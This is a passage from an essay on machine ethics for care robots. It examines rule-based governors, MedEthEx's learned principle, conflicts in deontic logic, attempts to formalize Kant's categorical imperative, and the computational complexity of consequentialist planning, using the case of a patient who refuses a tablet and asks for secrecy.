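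The design uses microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat. Software converts their readings into true-or-false statements, such as "the patient's voice is over a threshold", and compares these with six rules based on clinical manuals.

| Rule | What triggers it | Example of a response |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | Patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for too long | "Let's calm down now." |
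| No foul language | Patient uses too many offensive words | Same as for yelling |
| No interrupting | Patient talks over the carer, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | Same as for yelling |
| No withdrawal | Patient's voice stays below a threshold for too long | Asks if the patient feels bad, or tells a joke |
| Stay to the end | Seat sensor detects nobody for too long | Asks the patient to come back |
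| Keep everyone safe | Situation matches a risk listed beforehand | Asks them to stop |

When several rules apply, the robot follows an expert's order of priority, which puts safety first. It chooses at random between rules of equal priority. It also keeps a short record of its interventions so that it doesn't repeat one that has just failed.

An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and warned that the responses should not blame patients. Shim, Arkin and Pettinati (2017), in *Intervening Ethical Governor*, later put the system on a humanoid robot and interviewed people aged 60 or older about videos of its interventions. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers* reported that the team was considering less accusatory wording and planned to add physiological data to detect emotions better. Interviews about videos can show whether a response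 seems appropriate, but they give little evidence that the robot would recognize the right moment to intervene in a real therapy session.

A serious weakness of these rules is that a robot can misread the behaviour that triggers them. A patient may speak loudly because the carer is hard of hearing. Parkinson's disease often makes people speak softly, so the illness could trigger the rule against withdrawal. A patient may leave her seat to avoid a difficult conversation or to use the toilet. Even if she is avoiding the conversation, it isn't obvious that a robot should call a competent adult back to her chair.

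The rules also leave a gap, because five of the six concern only the patient's behaviour. A carer who shouted at the patient, swore at her or talked over her would break none of these five, and would trigger the safety rule only if somebody had listed such conduct as a risk. The robot could therefore ask a patient to calm down while ignoring the carer who had provoked her, although its purpose is to protect the dignity of both. The rules probably focus on the patient because Shim and Arkin drew partly on guidance for professionals who deal with angry patients. More rules could close the gap, but only if someone noticed it.

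### Learning when to challenge a refusal

The governor deals with competing rules by ranking them. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, instead tried to learn from cases how duties should be balanced. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the team began with JEREMY, a utilitarian program that calculated expected pleasure from a user's rough estimates. They moved on because most ethicists think such a calculation can justify violating one person's rights to increase total pleasure.

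Anderson and colleagues also rejected theories with a single absolute duty, such as Kant's requirement that people act only in ways they could will as a universal law. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed seven prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. These include keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues feared that this would let people rationalize whatever they wanted to do, so they looked for a decision procedure.

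The program MedEthEx advises on a single kind of dilemma, in which a health worker must either accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each action receives a level for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction.

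The team trained the program on four cases. The levels below appear in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Patient refuses a drug that would only ease symptoms because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
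| Patient refuses chemotherapy because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Depressed patient refuses simple surgery that could greatly improve his life | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

Accepting a patient's refusal scores +2 for autonomy only when the refusal is fully autonomous. The patient must understand the situation well enough and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

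MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples were the same four cases with the right and wrong actions swapped. The program learned to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit, and to accept the refusal otherwise.

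The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because harm and benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal may or may not be fully autonomous. The principle recommends accepting the refusal in 11 cases and trying again in 7. Anderson and colleagues emphasize that four training cases were enough to settle the other 14. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the religious patient's case alone settles all nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous. The verdicts also came only from two bioethicists' published views and the judgement of the team's own ethicist.

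The principle is sensible, and a nurse could read it and argue with it, which is an advantage over a hidden set of weights. But the program relies on a person to answer its questions about the patient, including whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and judging that is often the hardest part of the decision.

For the woman with the blood pressure tablets, the program's recommendation would depend on her reasons for refusing. If she understands the risk and still doesn't want the tablet, it would recommend accepting her refusal. If she has heard a false rumour about the drug and would probably come to some harm without it, the program would recommend trying again. It could not determine whether to tell her daughter, because none of its duties concerns confidentiality and neither of the actions it can recommend involves telling anyone.

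### The reminder robot

*Robot Be Good* describes how the Andersons later put a similar principle into a NAO robot that reminds people to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit of the medicine and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot uses these figures to work out how far each duty is satisfied or violated as the hours pass. It reminds the patient once reminding is preferable to waiting under its principle. It notifies an overseer, usually the doctor, only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

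This handles refusal better than a rule to report every missed dose. The robot can leave the woman alone in the morning and reconsider in the afternoon, and one missed blood pressure tablet might never justify a report. Still, the timing depends on what the doctor enters. A doctor who is more worried about the missed dose will make the robot report sooner, just as a manufacturer could by setting a lower penalty for overriding the woman's wishes.

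The design also assumes that the overseer is entitled to know. The calculation includes the woman's request for secrecy only as part of her autonomy, if at all, and the robot would need another duty to account for a daughter with her own instructions.

### Three rules for one tablet

Deontic logic, the logic of "ought", shows exactly how the rules in the medication case conflict. Let r stand for "the robot tells the daughter" and n for "the robot tells a nurse". The operator O stands for "ought", so that O(r) means that the robot ought to tell the daughter. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the rules are:

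- Keep confidences: O(¬r)
- Obey the reporting order: O(r)
- Prevent harm: O(r ∨ n), if the missed dose is dangerous

The duty to prevent harm is compatible with either of the other rules. The robot could tell a nurse, which would protect the woman without breaking her request as she worded it. If the designer interprets the request as covering everyone, the rules also include O(¬n), which forbids telling a nurse. Under either interpretation, the woman's request contradicts her daughter's order, however small the medical risk. A filter that blocked every violation would block both telling the daughter and not telling her, leaving the robot with no permissible action.

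Standard deontic logic assumes that obligations never conflict, so if something ought to happen, it is false that it ought not to happen. If a robot is given two obligations that do conflict, a contradiction can be proved from them in four lines.

1. O(r), from the daughter's order
2. O(¬r), from the woman's request
3. O(r) → ¬O(¬r), because obligations never conflict
4. ¬O(¬r), from lines 1 and 3

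Line 4 denies line 2, so the system is inconsistent, and in classical logic anything at all follows from an inconsistency.

A designer might drop the principle in line 3 and simply admit that obligations can conflict. But standard deontic logic has two other features that cause trouble. If two things are each obligatory, doing both is obligatory. And if something is obligatory, so is whatever logically follows from it. With ∧ for "and", and q for any statement whatever, the result is:

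1. O(r)
2. O(¬r)
3. O(r ∧ ¬r), by combining lines 1 and 2
4. O(q), because a contradiction logically implies every statement

Since q can be anything, the robot ought to wake the woman every hour and also ought not to. Everything is now obligatory, so the rules no longer guide the robot. Logicians can prevent this by refusing to combine obligations, but then a robot that ought to bring the tablet and ought to bring water can't conclude that it ought to bring both. It would also still have two incompatible instructions about the daughter.

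Few robots would fail this spectacularly, because most do not derive every consequence of their rules. An ordinary program might run whichever rule came first in the code, or promise secrecy and then send the report. This is arguably worse than an error message, because an accident of programming would settle a moral question without anyone noticing.

The conflict is also easy to miss beforehand. The rules "if a dose is missed, tell the daughter" and "if the user asks for secrecy, say nothing" conflict only when a user misses a dose and asks the robot to keep it secret.

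Anderson and colleagues similarly complain that Ross's theory becomes inconsistent when one duty makes an action right and another makes it wrong. This seems too harsh, because Ross's duties are prima facie. Each counts for or against an action without settling whether the robot ought to do it, so two duties can conflict without contradiction. Anderson and colleagues' other complaint, that Ross doesn't provide a way to reach a verdict, is much stronger.

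### What the repairs cost

An early way to resolve conflicts between a robot's rules was to rank them. Asimov's three laws, from his science fiction of the 1940s, put keeping people from harm first, obeying orders second and the robot's own safety last. Suppose a woman misses a tablet, and she and her daughter give the robot opposite orders about it. If missing the tablet counts as harm, the robot must act, whatever the woman wants. If it doesn't, both orders fall under the second law, and the ranking doesn't determine which one the robot should follow.

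Asimov himself saw such problems. In his story "Runaround" (1942), a robot circles a pool of selenium because its unusually strong drive to protect itself exactly balances a casually worded order. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take the stories to show that resolving conflicts between principles requires experience, wisdom and intuition.

A designer could resolve the medication case by ranking people as well as rules, so that the user's orders come before her relatives'. This is probably right for a competent adult, but less clearly so for someone with advanced dementia. Strict rankings also ignore how much is at stake. A robot that ranks confidentiality above preventing harm would keep the woman's secret even while she has a stroke, and with the order reversed it would break any confidence to avoid the slightest risk of harm.

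Defeasible rules, such as "keep confidences unless the user is in serious danger", avoid these extremes because they hold only when no exception applies. In a defeasible logic, the robot can withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information, so a sudden high blood pressure reading could end its duty to stay silent. People reason in much the same way. But someone must write the exceptions and teach the robot to recognize "serious danger", which brings back both of Stenseke's conditions. When two defeasible rules conflict and neither has priority, a cautious system draws no conclusion, while a bolder one chooses one of the two. The woman also needs to know the exceptions before she confides in the robot, or she can't tell how far to rely on its silence.

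Weighing duties, as MedEthEx does, takes account of how far an action satisfies or violates each duty, and it needs no complete list of exceptions. But it requires numerical levels for each duty and training cases with agreed answers. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their system can learn a principle only to the extent that ethical experts agree. Experts may well agree that a patient can refuse an antibiotic on religious grounds, but they are less likely to agree about a secret between a mother and a daughter who helps to care for her.

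### Is weighing duties still deontology?

A robot that weighs duties as numbers looks rather like one that maximizes value. Anderson and colleagues accept part of this comparison, saying they borrowed from utilitarianism when they combined a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level. Two of their three duties, preventing harm and doing good, also concern results.

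Even so, MedEthEx does not simply add up its levels. Suppose it did, with positive weights N for preventing harm, B for benefit and A for autonomy. In the religious patient's case, accepting the refusal is better by 3 levels on autonomy and worse by 4 on each of the others, so the ethicists' answer requires

3A > 4N + 4B.

In the chemotherapy case, trying again is better by 2 levels on harm and on benefit and worse by 2 on autonomy. That requires 2N + 2B > 2A, and therefore

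4N + 4B > 4A.

Together these imply that 3A is greater than 4A, which is impossible when A is positive, so no fixed weights can reproduce the ethicists' answers even in these two cases. Under the learned principle, a patient's fully autonomous refusal is decisive however much harm follows, as a deontologist would expect if the patient has a right to refuse.

A consequentialist could reply that the problem is the scale. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal could score 21 points, and accepting any other refusal 5. Trying again could score 3 points for each level by which it does better on harm and 2 for each level by which it does better on benefit. Choosing the option with the higher total would then match the learned principle in all 18 cases. So we cannot tell from the program's verdicts alone whether it applies a right or gives autonomy a very high value.

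The two views could diverge in a different kind of case, where overriding one patient's refusal would prevent other people from overriding two similar refusals. Someone who wanted to maximize respect for autonomy would override the one refusal, while a deontologist would normally not. MedEthEx never faces this choice, because it compares two ways of treating a single patient. It is best described as a mixture that gives deontological priority to autonomous refusals and compares harms and benefits in the remaining cases. This is consistent with Ross's own theory, which combines both kinds of duty, but it means that the difficulty of assigning numbers to different goods affects duty-based robots too.

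### Rules for narrow domains

Defenders of rules can answer many of these objections by choosing easier tasks. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) proposed a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. Its decision tree first checks whether something is in the way, then whether it is an animal and how big it is. A cat is too large to vacuum up, but the robot has to stop for a ladybird and, if necessary, tell the user. Since a piece of pizza can also be red with spots, Bendel suggests combining colour sensors with pattern and image recognition. Notes on the tree give the moral or practical reason for each branch.

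LADYBIRD was still a design with a student project planned around it, so it provides no evidence about performance. It does show why narrow domains are attractive, since recognizing a ladybird is a manageable engineering problem and stopping for one is hardly ever wrong. Bendel also argues that moral machines don't need an ethics everyone shares. In a household, he says, the owner's morality is often enough, and people who want a robot that vacuums up spiders can buy a different model.

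van Wynsberghe and Robbins likewise recommend restricting where unpredictable machines operate. Nobody worries about the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, because it can only affect the game. They use this as an argument against building artificial moral agents at all, since safety features and a limited context may be enough. It is an equally good argument for simple rules in the machines that remain.

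Medicine offers some domains of this kind. Anderson and colleagues chose medical ethics partly because they found more agreement there than in other areas of applied ethics. They limited their system, MedEthEx, to one dilemma, and it never got beyond an early prototype. Meier, Hein and colleagues have since built METHAD, an algorithm that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. Both systems advise people who can supply missing facts and reject a bad recommendation, so their rules don't have to be as complete as those of a robot acting alone.

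Reminding someone to take a tablet is also a less narrow task than it seems, because the robot does it in a home, where people have secrets and relatives give orders. Bendel's appeal to the owner doesn't help if a daughter bought the robot and her mother has to live with it.

A manufacturer could narrow the task further by having the robot explain, before its first reminder, who will hear about missed doses. The woman could then accept those terms or refuse the robot. This would prevent the conflict in most cases without requiring any moral reasoning from the robot. But it would also give her a reason to tell the robot less about why she doesn't want the tablet, and the designer would still need a rule for what the robot should do if she withdraws her consent.

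## Whether a machine can apply Kant's test of universal law

People either wrote the rules in these designs themselves or had a program generalize them from experts' verdicts. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that a single principle, the categorical imperative, determines which rules a rational being may act on. It is categorical because it applies to people whatever they want. Olson (2026) explains in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that the principle appeals to machine ethicists because it doesn't name any particular act as right or wrong, so programmers would not have to list their moral intuitions beforehand.

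Kant stated the categorical imperative in several ways. The formula of universal law requires people to act only on principles they could also will everyone to follow. The formula of humanity forbids them to treat any person, themselves included, merely as a means and not also as an end. A patient who asks a nurse for tablets does nothing wrong, because she uses the nurse as a means but not merely as a means. Researchers have tried to program both formulas.

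### Testing a false promise

The universal-law formula applies to maxims. A maxim is the principle on which a person understands herself to be acting. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in dividing it into a circumstance, an act and a purpose. Kant's best-known example is roughly "When I am short of money, I will promise to repay a loan, although I don't intend to, in order to get cash." The test goes as follows:

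1. Suppose that everyone adopts the maxim, so that all people who need cash make false promises to repay.
2. Work out what would follow. Lenders would learn that these promises are worthless and would stop lending.
3. Imagine the original borrower acting on her maxim in that world. She makes her promise and gets no money.
4. Look for a contradiction. She wills the promise as a way to get cash, and she also wills a world in which it is no such thing. She therefore may not act on the maxim.

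Olson stresses that the borrower's likes and dislikes are irrelevant. She has to determine whether she can will such a world without contradiction.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction makes a maxim fail Kant's test. On the logical reading, false promising fails because promising would disappear if everyone did it. This reading has trouble with violence, since people could still kill even if everyone else did. Another reading appeals to purposes that rational beings supposedly have by nature. The steps above use the practical reading, as do Singh and Olson. On this reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim.

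### Three ways to run the test

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered how a computer might carry out this reasoning. The simplest method is to check a universalized maxim for plain contradiction and use the result to classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers had already acknowledged in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that such a test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. For example, "Everyone who needs cash makes false promises" is consistent until someone adds that lenders would notice, a fact that logic alone does not supply.

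Powers's second method adds common-sense knowledge and a nonmonotonic logic, which allows rules to have exceptions. Ordinary knowledge about promises also allows for exceptions, because people generally believe promises even though others sometimes break them.

Olson's formal proof about the false promise lacks such flexibility because it assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one. On that assumption, the borrower's own false promise would destroy everyone's trust, so her maxim would defeat itself even if nobody copied her, and the contradiction would follow without the universal law. Olson accepts, citing Powers, that promising survives occasional failures, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic. This would help, but someone would still have to tell the machine how many broken promises lenders will tolerate.

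The remaining method treats moral deliberation as a search for coherence, similar to the way people revise their beliefs. The machine compares a new maxim with those it already holds and changes something if they don't fit together. The result depends on which maxims the machine starts with, which is a weakness because two robots could both end up with coherent principles and still make different decisions. A care robot that began with the maxim that relatives should know about a patient's health might reject the woman's request for secrecy, while one that began with a maxim of confidentiality might reject her daughter's order instead.

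Lindner and Bentzen (2018) point out in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that Powers did not work out any of these methods in detail. They still considered formalizing the universal-law test an open problem.

### One silence, two descriptions

Even a machine that reasoned perfectly would need a maxim to test. Suppose the woman refuses her tablet and the robot doesn't report it to her daughter. The robot has both concealed a missed dose and kept a competent adult's confidence, and these two descriptions lead to different verdicts.

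| Maxim | If every care robot acted on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| When a user misses a dose, conceal it so that her family will think she took it | Families learn that silence proves nothing, so concealment no longer convinces them | Forbidden |
| When a competent adult confides something about her health, keep it private so that she can decide who knows | People continue to confide in robots and to decide who knows | Permitted |

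A Kantian can reply that only one of these is the real maxim, the principle the agent is actually acting on. A person who is honest with herself can often tell which it is. A robot has only the goals in its software, which may be as uninformative as "complete the morning round". Somebody has to write the maxim for it, or write a program that does so, and the wording may decide whether the action passes the test. Olson acknowledges this difficulty, noting that a murder might pass under the true description "destroys a collection of cells".

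The amount of detail in a maxim also matters. Singh discusses the maxim of a man who lies for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. So few people share his name that lying would still work if they all followed the maxim. Philosophers call this tailoring, and a designer could tailor the first maxim in the table by limiting it to users with green front doors who refuse a tablet on the first Tuesday in March. Families would still trust the robot's silence, so the deceptive maxim would pass the test.

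A maxim can also fail Kant's test because it is too broad. An example is "Whatever a patient tells me, I will tell nobody, so that she stays well." If every care robot followed it, nurses would not hear about chest pains and patients would be worse off, so the maxim would defeat its own purpose. A robot with no narrower maxim to act on could not keep even a harmless secret, such as a plan for a birthday present.

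Olson prevents tailoring by leaving circumstances out of the maxim and keeping only the act and the purpose. This has a serious drawback, because the maxim then can't specify whether the woman is competent to refuse her tablet.

*Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) discusses an older form of the problem that the philosophers Jonathan Dancy and Elizabeth Anscombe raised. In Dancy's example, causing someone pain seems wrong, but it may be acceptable if the pain is a lawful punishment, and wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. Kant's test can assess a maxim that includes these facts, but it doesn't require anyone to include them. Barbara Herman's answer is that people learn which features of a situation matter through their moral education. That is plausible, but it means that people must make many of the moral judgments before they apply the test.

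Sanwoolu thinks that language models could do this preliminary work. To illustrate, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini for the maxim of a man called Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first suggested that Harry would use the oven even though it wasted energy, and concluded that this could not be a universal law. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini suggested that Harry would use whatever appliances he had, or that he couldn't afford a better oven. It found the last one harder to judge.

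A single conversation is weak evidence, and this one illustrates the problem at least as much as a solution. Gemini could produce several plausible maxims, but nothing in the question showed which one was Harry's. A better model might write better maxims, but it would still need information about why he used the oven.

### What Singh's program proved

Singh implemented the universal-law test in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check formal proofs. For a maxim M with circumstance C, act A and purpose G, the main definitions are:

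- A person wills M if, in every possible situation where C holds, that person does A.
- M is effective for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills M.
- M is not universalizable if it stops being effective once everyone wills it.

Singh then added the axiom that people may not act on a well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. A maxim is well-formed if its circumstance does not already contain the act or the purpose. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" breaks this rule. Singh found that without this restriction, which philosophers had not discussed, the axiom led to inconsistency. Discovering the need for it is a benefit of formal work even if no one puts the program into a robot.

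With the restriction, the software found a model in which all the axioms are true, so they do not contradict one another. Singh also proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. The results differ because a lie achieves its purpose only if somebody believes it, while a joke can amuse people who know it is untrue. Singh had to supply the maxims and the definitions of lying and joking for these proofs, and had to assume that nobody will believe a particular falsehood if everyone utters it.

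Another proof concerns a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that lying to him can pass the test because he conceals his plan and assumes that the person at the door knows nothing about it. The lie would therefore still fool him even if everyone in that position lied. Singh encoded several assumptions about belief to represent this argument, and the program found the lie permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the proof did not use those assumptions because they were too weak to produce a prohibition, so the program reached Korsgaard's conclusion without reproducing her reasoning.

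This matters for robots because they often lack relevant facts. Olson's logic permits any maxim that doesn't lead to a contradiction, so it would permit the false promise if it lacked facts about when people believe promises and lend money. A care robot using this logic would become more permissive the fewer facts it had about people.

Singh also ran eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether obligations can contradict each other. The new system passed all eight, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic passed none. Singh chose the tests and developed the system against them, so the results mainly show that the system fits one interpretation of Kant. Singh says it is not ready for practical use, partly because nobody has worked out how to translate real situations into maxims.

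Singh argues that Kantian ethics needs less knowledge of the world than consequentialism does, because the test examines the structure of a maxim rather than all the results of an act. The medication case casts some doubt on this. Suppose the robot's maxim is to report missed doses to a relative so that she can help. The verdict depends on whether patients would start hiding their tablets if every robot did the same. Predicting how a whole society would behave may be harder than predicting how one woman and her daughter would.

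### Programming the humanity formula

Lindner and Bentzen avoid universal laws by formalizing the humanity formula. Their software takes a model of a situation, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, the goal of each action, and whom each event helps or harms. Equations in the model describe what causes what. One event counts as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first.

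An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none of its goals harms her. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. On the narrower one, the action does this if it affects her through something that helps bring about a goal. On the wider one, any direct consequence that affects her is enough. The rule is then

a is permitted if and only if, for every person p, Means(p) → End(p).

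In one version of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping the money forever. Borrowing affects Alice and achieves Bob's goal, but the goal harms her, so the rule forbids it. The rule also forbids Bob from giving Alice flowers solely to make Celia happy, even though everyone benefits. If he adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the rule permits the gift.

The choice of definition can change the verdict. Suppose Bob can divert a runaway tram from five people toward one. The narrower definition permits this, because the one person's death does nothing to save the five. The wider definition forbids it, because the diversion directly affects the one person, who benefits from none of Bob's goals. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice to whoever builds the model. They also say they cannot handle Kant's claim that a talented person has a duty not to waste his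 abilities.

They acknowledge that their examples do not prove the definitions correct "in any formal sense". The examples show that software can compute a verdict once a person has supplied the goals, the causal equations and the effects on everyone involved.

The medication case shows a more serious weakness, which is that the rule gives no special weight to the woman's refusal. The rule forbids the robot to report her missed dose only to reassure her daughter, because that treats the woman merely as a means. But if the designer adds her health to the robot's goals, the rule permits the same report, even when the model records that it upsets her. Upsetting her is not one of the robot's goals, and only harms among those goals count against treating her as an end. Many Kantians would object strongly, because overriding a competent adult's decision for her own good is a familiar way of failing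 to respect her as an end.

### May a Kantian build a Kantian machine?

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a separate objection, which would apply even if all the programming worked. White sets out the argument in *Autonomous Reboot*. Its main steps are:

1. A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, and this freedom includes the ability to act wrongly.
2. A genuine Kantian machine would therefore have to be rational and free.
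3. Such a being would be an end in itself, with dignity and a claim to rights like those of humans.
4. Machine ethicists want to build machines that reliably follow rules and serve human purposes.
5. Building a free and rational being for that use treats it merely as a means.
6. The categorical imperative therefore forbids people to build it.

If the designers fail to make the machine free, they have not wronged it, but they have built a tool that obeys other people's rules rather than a Kantian agent.

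Step 5 is the most doubtful. Parents who have a child partly for help on the farm don't treat her merely as a means if they also let her choose her own life. Tonkens's argument is strong against building a free machine and keeping it obedient, but weaker against building one at all. White even argues that Kant's ethics requires people to create fully autonomous machines. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argue instead that robots cannot meet Kant's standards of moral agency, and that people may prevent them from becoming moral persons. In *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, Anthony Beavers reaches a similar practical conclusion. He thinks people can only want robots that simulate moral behaviour, since a real moral agent must be able to act immorally.

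Sanwoolu accepts that machines cannot be Kantian agents but denies that they need to be. A child may tell the truth because her parents insist on it, long before she understands why honesty matters. Kant distinguished acting in conformity with duty from acting out of respect for duty. Some philosophers object that duties can apply only to moral agents. Sanwoolu replies that designers can constrain a machine with a moral principle without holding it accountable. This seems right, and it answers Tonkens, because a machine that lacks freedom is not an end in itself in Kant's sense.

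The reply raises the question of whose maxim should be tested. If the robot has no will of its own, the obvious candidates are the people who decide how it behaves, and they can apply the test without special software. Suppose a manufacturer adopts the maxim "When patients are reluctant to talk, we will make our robots promise secrecy and report to relatives anyway, so that patients confide in them." If every manufacturer did this, patients would stop confiding in robots, and the maxim would fail for the same reason as the false promise. The policy of telling users in advance who will hear about missed doses would probably pass, but so would a policy of keeping every competent user's confidence, so the manufacturer would need some other reason to choose between them.

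## How much computation each theory demands

A manufacturer could spend months comparing the likely results of those two policies before choosing one, but a care robot has to respond while the woman who refused her tablet is still in the room. Whether a moral theory can guide the robot therefore depends partly on how much computation the theory requires. Stenseke studied this question for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size.

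### How computer scientists classify hard problems

Complexity theorists count steps instead of seconds because the number of steps doesn't depend on the computer's speed. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². It is exponential if each addition to the problem multiplies the number of steps, as with 2ⁿ. As n goes from 20 to 40, n² grows from 400 to 1,600, while 2ⁿ grows from just over a million to over a trillion. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a polynomial number of steps.

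The manager of a nursing service might want to know whether some selection of home visits of different lengths would exactly fill an eight-hour shift. The manager can check any proposed selection by adding up the times, but finding one that works may be much harder, because 60 visits allow more than a billion billion selections. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems like this one, for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

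A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as anything in NP, and probably harder. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

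These labels describe the worst case as problems grow without limit. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless in practice, while an exponential method can work well if n never exceeds 5.

### Counting the plans

Stenseke first considers the easiest case for a consequentialist machine, in which it can query an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the exact moral value of an action's outcome in one step. The machine queries the oracle about each action in turn and stores the best one so far. This takes 3 + 5n steps for n actions, so the work grows linearly with the number of actions. If the machine evaluates each action on several values, such as health and privacy, and adds up the results, it needs one query per value for each action, which is still polynomial.

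This is roughly the task of a consequence engine that scores single moves. But a care robot can respond to a refused tablet with several actions at once, and the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its actions' values. Telling the nurse might help, and so might telling the daughter, but if the robot tells both, each may assume that the other will visit. The oracle therefore has to value every combination separately. Ten possible actions give 55 sets of one or two actions, which is manageable. With no limit on the size of a set, n actions give 2ⁿ − 1 sets of one or more.

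The order of the actions also matters. Asking the woman's permission and then calling the nurse is very different from calling the nurse and then asking permission. If a plan can use each action at most once, the number of ordered plans is

n!/(n−1)! + n!/(n−2)! + … + n!/0!,

where n! means n × (n−1) × … × 1, and 0! equals 1. The total is about 2.7 times n!, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential. The table gives the time for a robot that checks a million plans a second.

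| Possible actions | Sets of actions | Ordered plans | Time to check all ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | 64 millionths of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | About 10 seconds |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 3.6 trillion | About 41 days |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 billion billion | About 210,000 years |

Faster hardware helps little. A computer a thousand times as fast would still need about 210 years for 20 actions, and in 41 days it could handle 17 actions instead of 15. Ignoring the order of the actions makes the search far easier, but longer lists still take too long. A computer checking a billion sets a second would need about 37 years for 60 actions.

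The calculation understates the robot's task in some ways, because it assumes that the robot has an oracle, never needs to repeat an action, and faces a situation that doesn't change while it computes. But it also overstates the task by assuming that any combination of actions might have any value. If the values added up, the robot could choose every action with a positive value and finish in n steps. If only pairs of actions affected each other, a designer could describe 20 actions with 20 individual values and 190 values for pairs, instead of more than a million values for sets. Finding the best set would still be NP-hard in general, but a program could exploit the pattern. How much computation the robot needs in practice depends on how much its actions interfere with one another, which nobody can determine from the moral theory alone.

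### Uncertain and hidden facts

A real robot has to estimate what its actions will cause, because it has no oracle. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts directly affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. For the care robot, arrows might run from a missed tablet to high blood pressure, then to dizziness, then to a fall. The robot could then calculate how likely the woman is to fall if she has missed two tablets and says she feels dizzy.

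When the facts form a simple chain, a program can eliminate them one at a time. For n facts with v possible values each, this takes about n × v² steps, or 120 for 30 yes-or-no facts. Listing every combination would take over a billion. But most facts about a household do not form a chain. The daughter's visits may affect her mother's mood, appetite and willingness to take tablets, which may also affect one another. Stenseke reports that inference in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, whether the answer is exact or approximated to a guaranteed accuracy.

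Some restrictions make the problem tractable. One algorithm produces good approximations in polynomial time as long as no conditional probability is extremely close to zero. Stenseke warns that a restricted network may not match reality. This is a serious drawback in a care robot, which is there to guard against very unlikely events such as a stroke after one missed tablet.

The robot also has to act without knowing some relevant facts, because it can't directly observe whether the woman refuses because the drug makes her feel ill or because she has quarrelled with her daughter. Researchers model such situations as partially observable Markov decision processes. The robot assigns a probability to each hidden possibility, updates the probabilities after every observation, and values actions partly for what they would reveal. In such a model, asking the woman whether the tablets make her dizzy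 is worth doing even though asking doesn't itself make her better off.

A plan for this kind of problem must specify what to do after every possible series of answers. Suppose the robot can take four actions and receives one of two answers after each. Over three steps it has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible plans. Over five steps it has 31 decision points and about 4.6 billion billion possible plans. Good software does not examine them all, but finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete over a finite period and undecidable over an infinite one.

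A designer can limit the effect of the undecidability result by giving less weight to later events. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first 44 steps makes up less than 1% of the total weight. The robot can ignore those later steps with little loss, but it still has to solve a 44-step problem of the PSPACE-complete kind.

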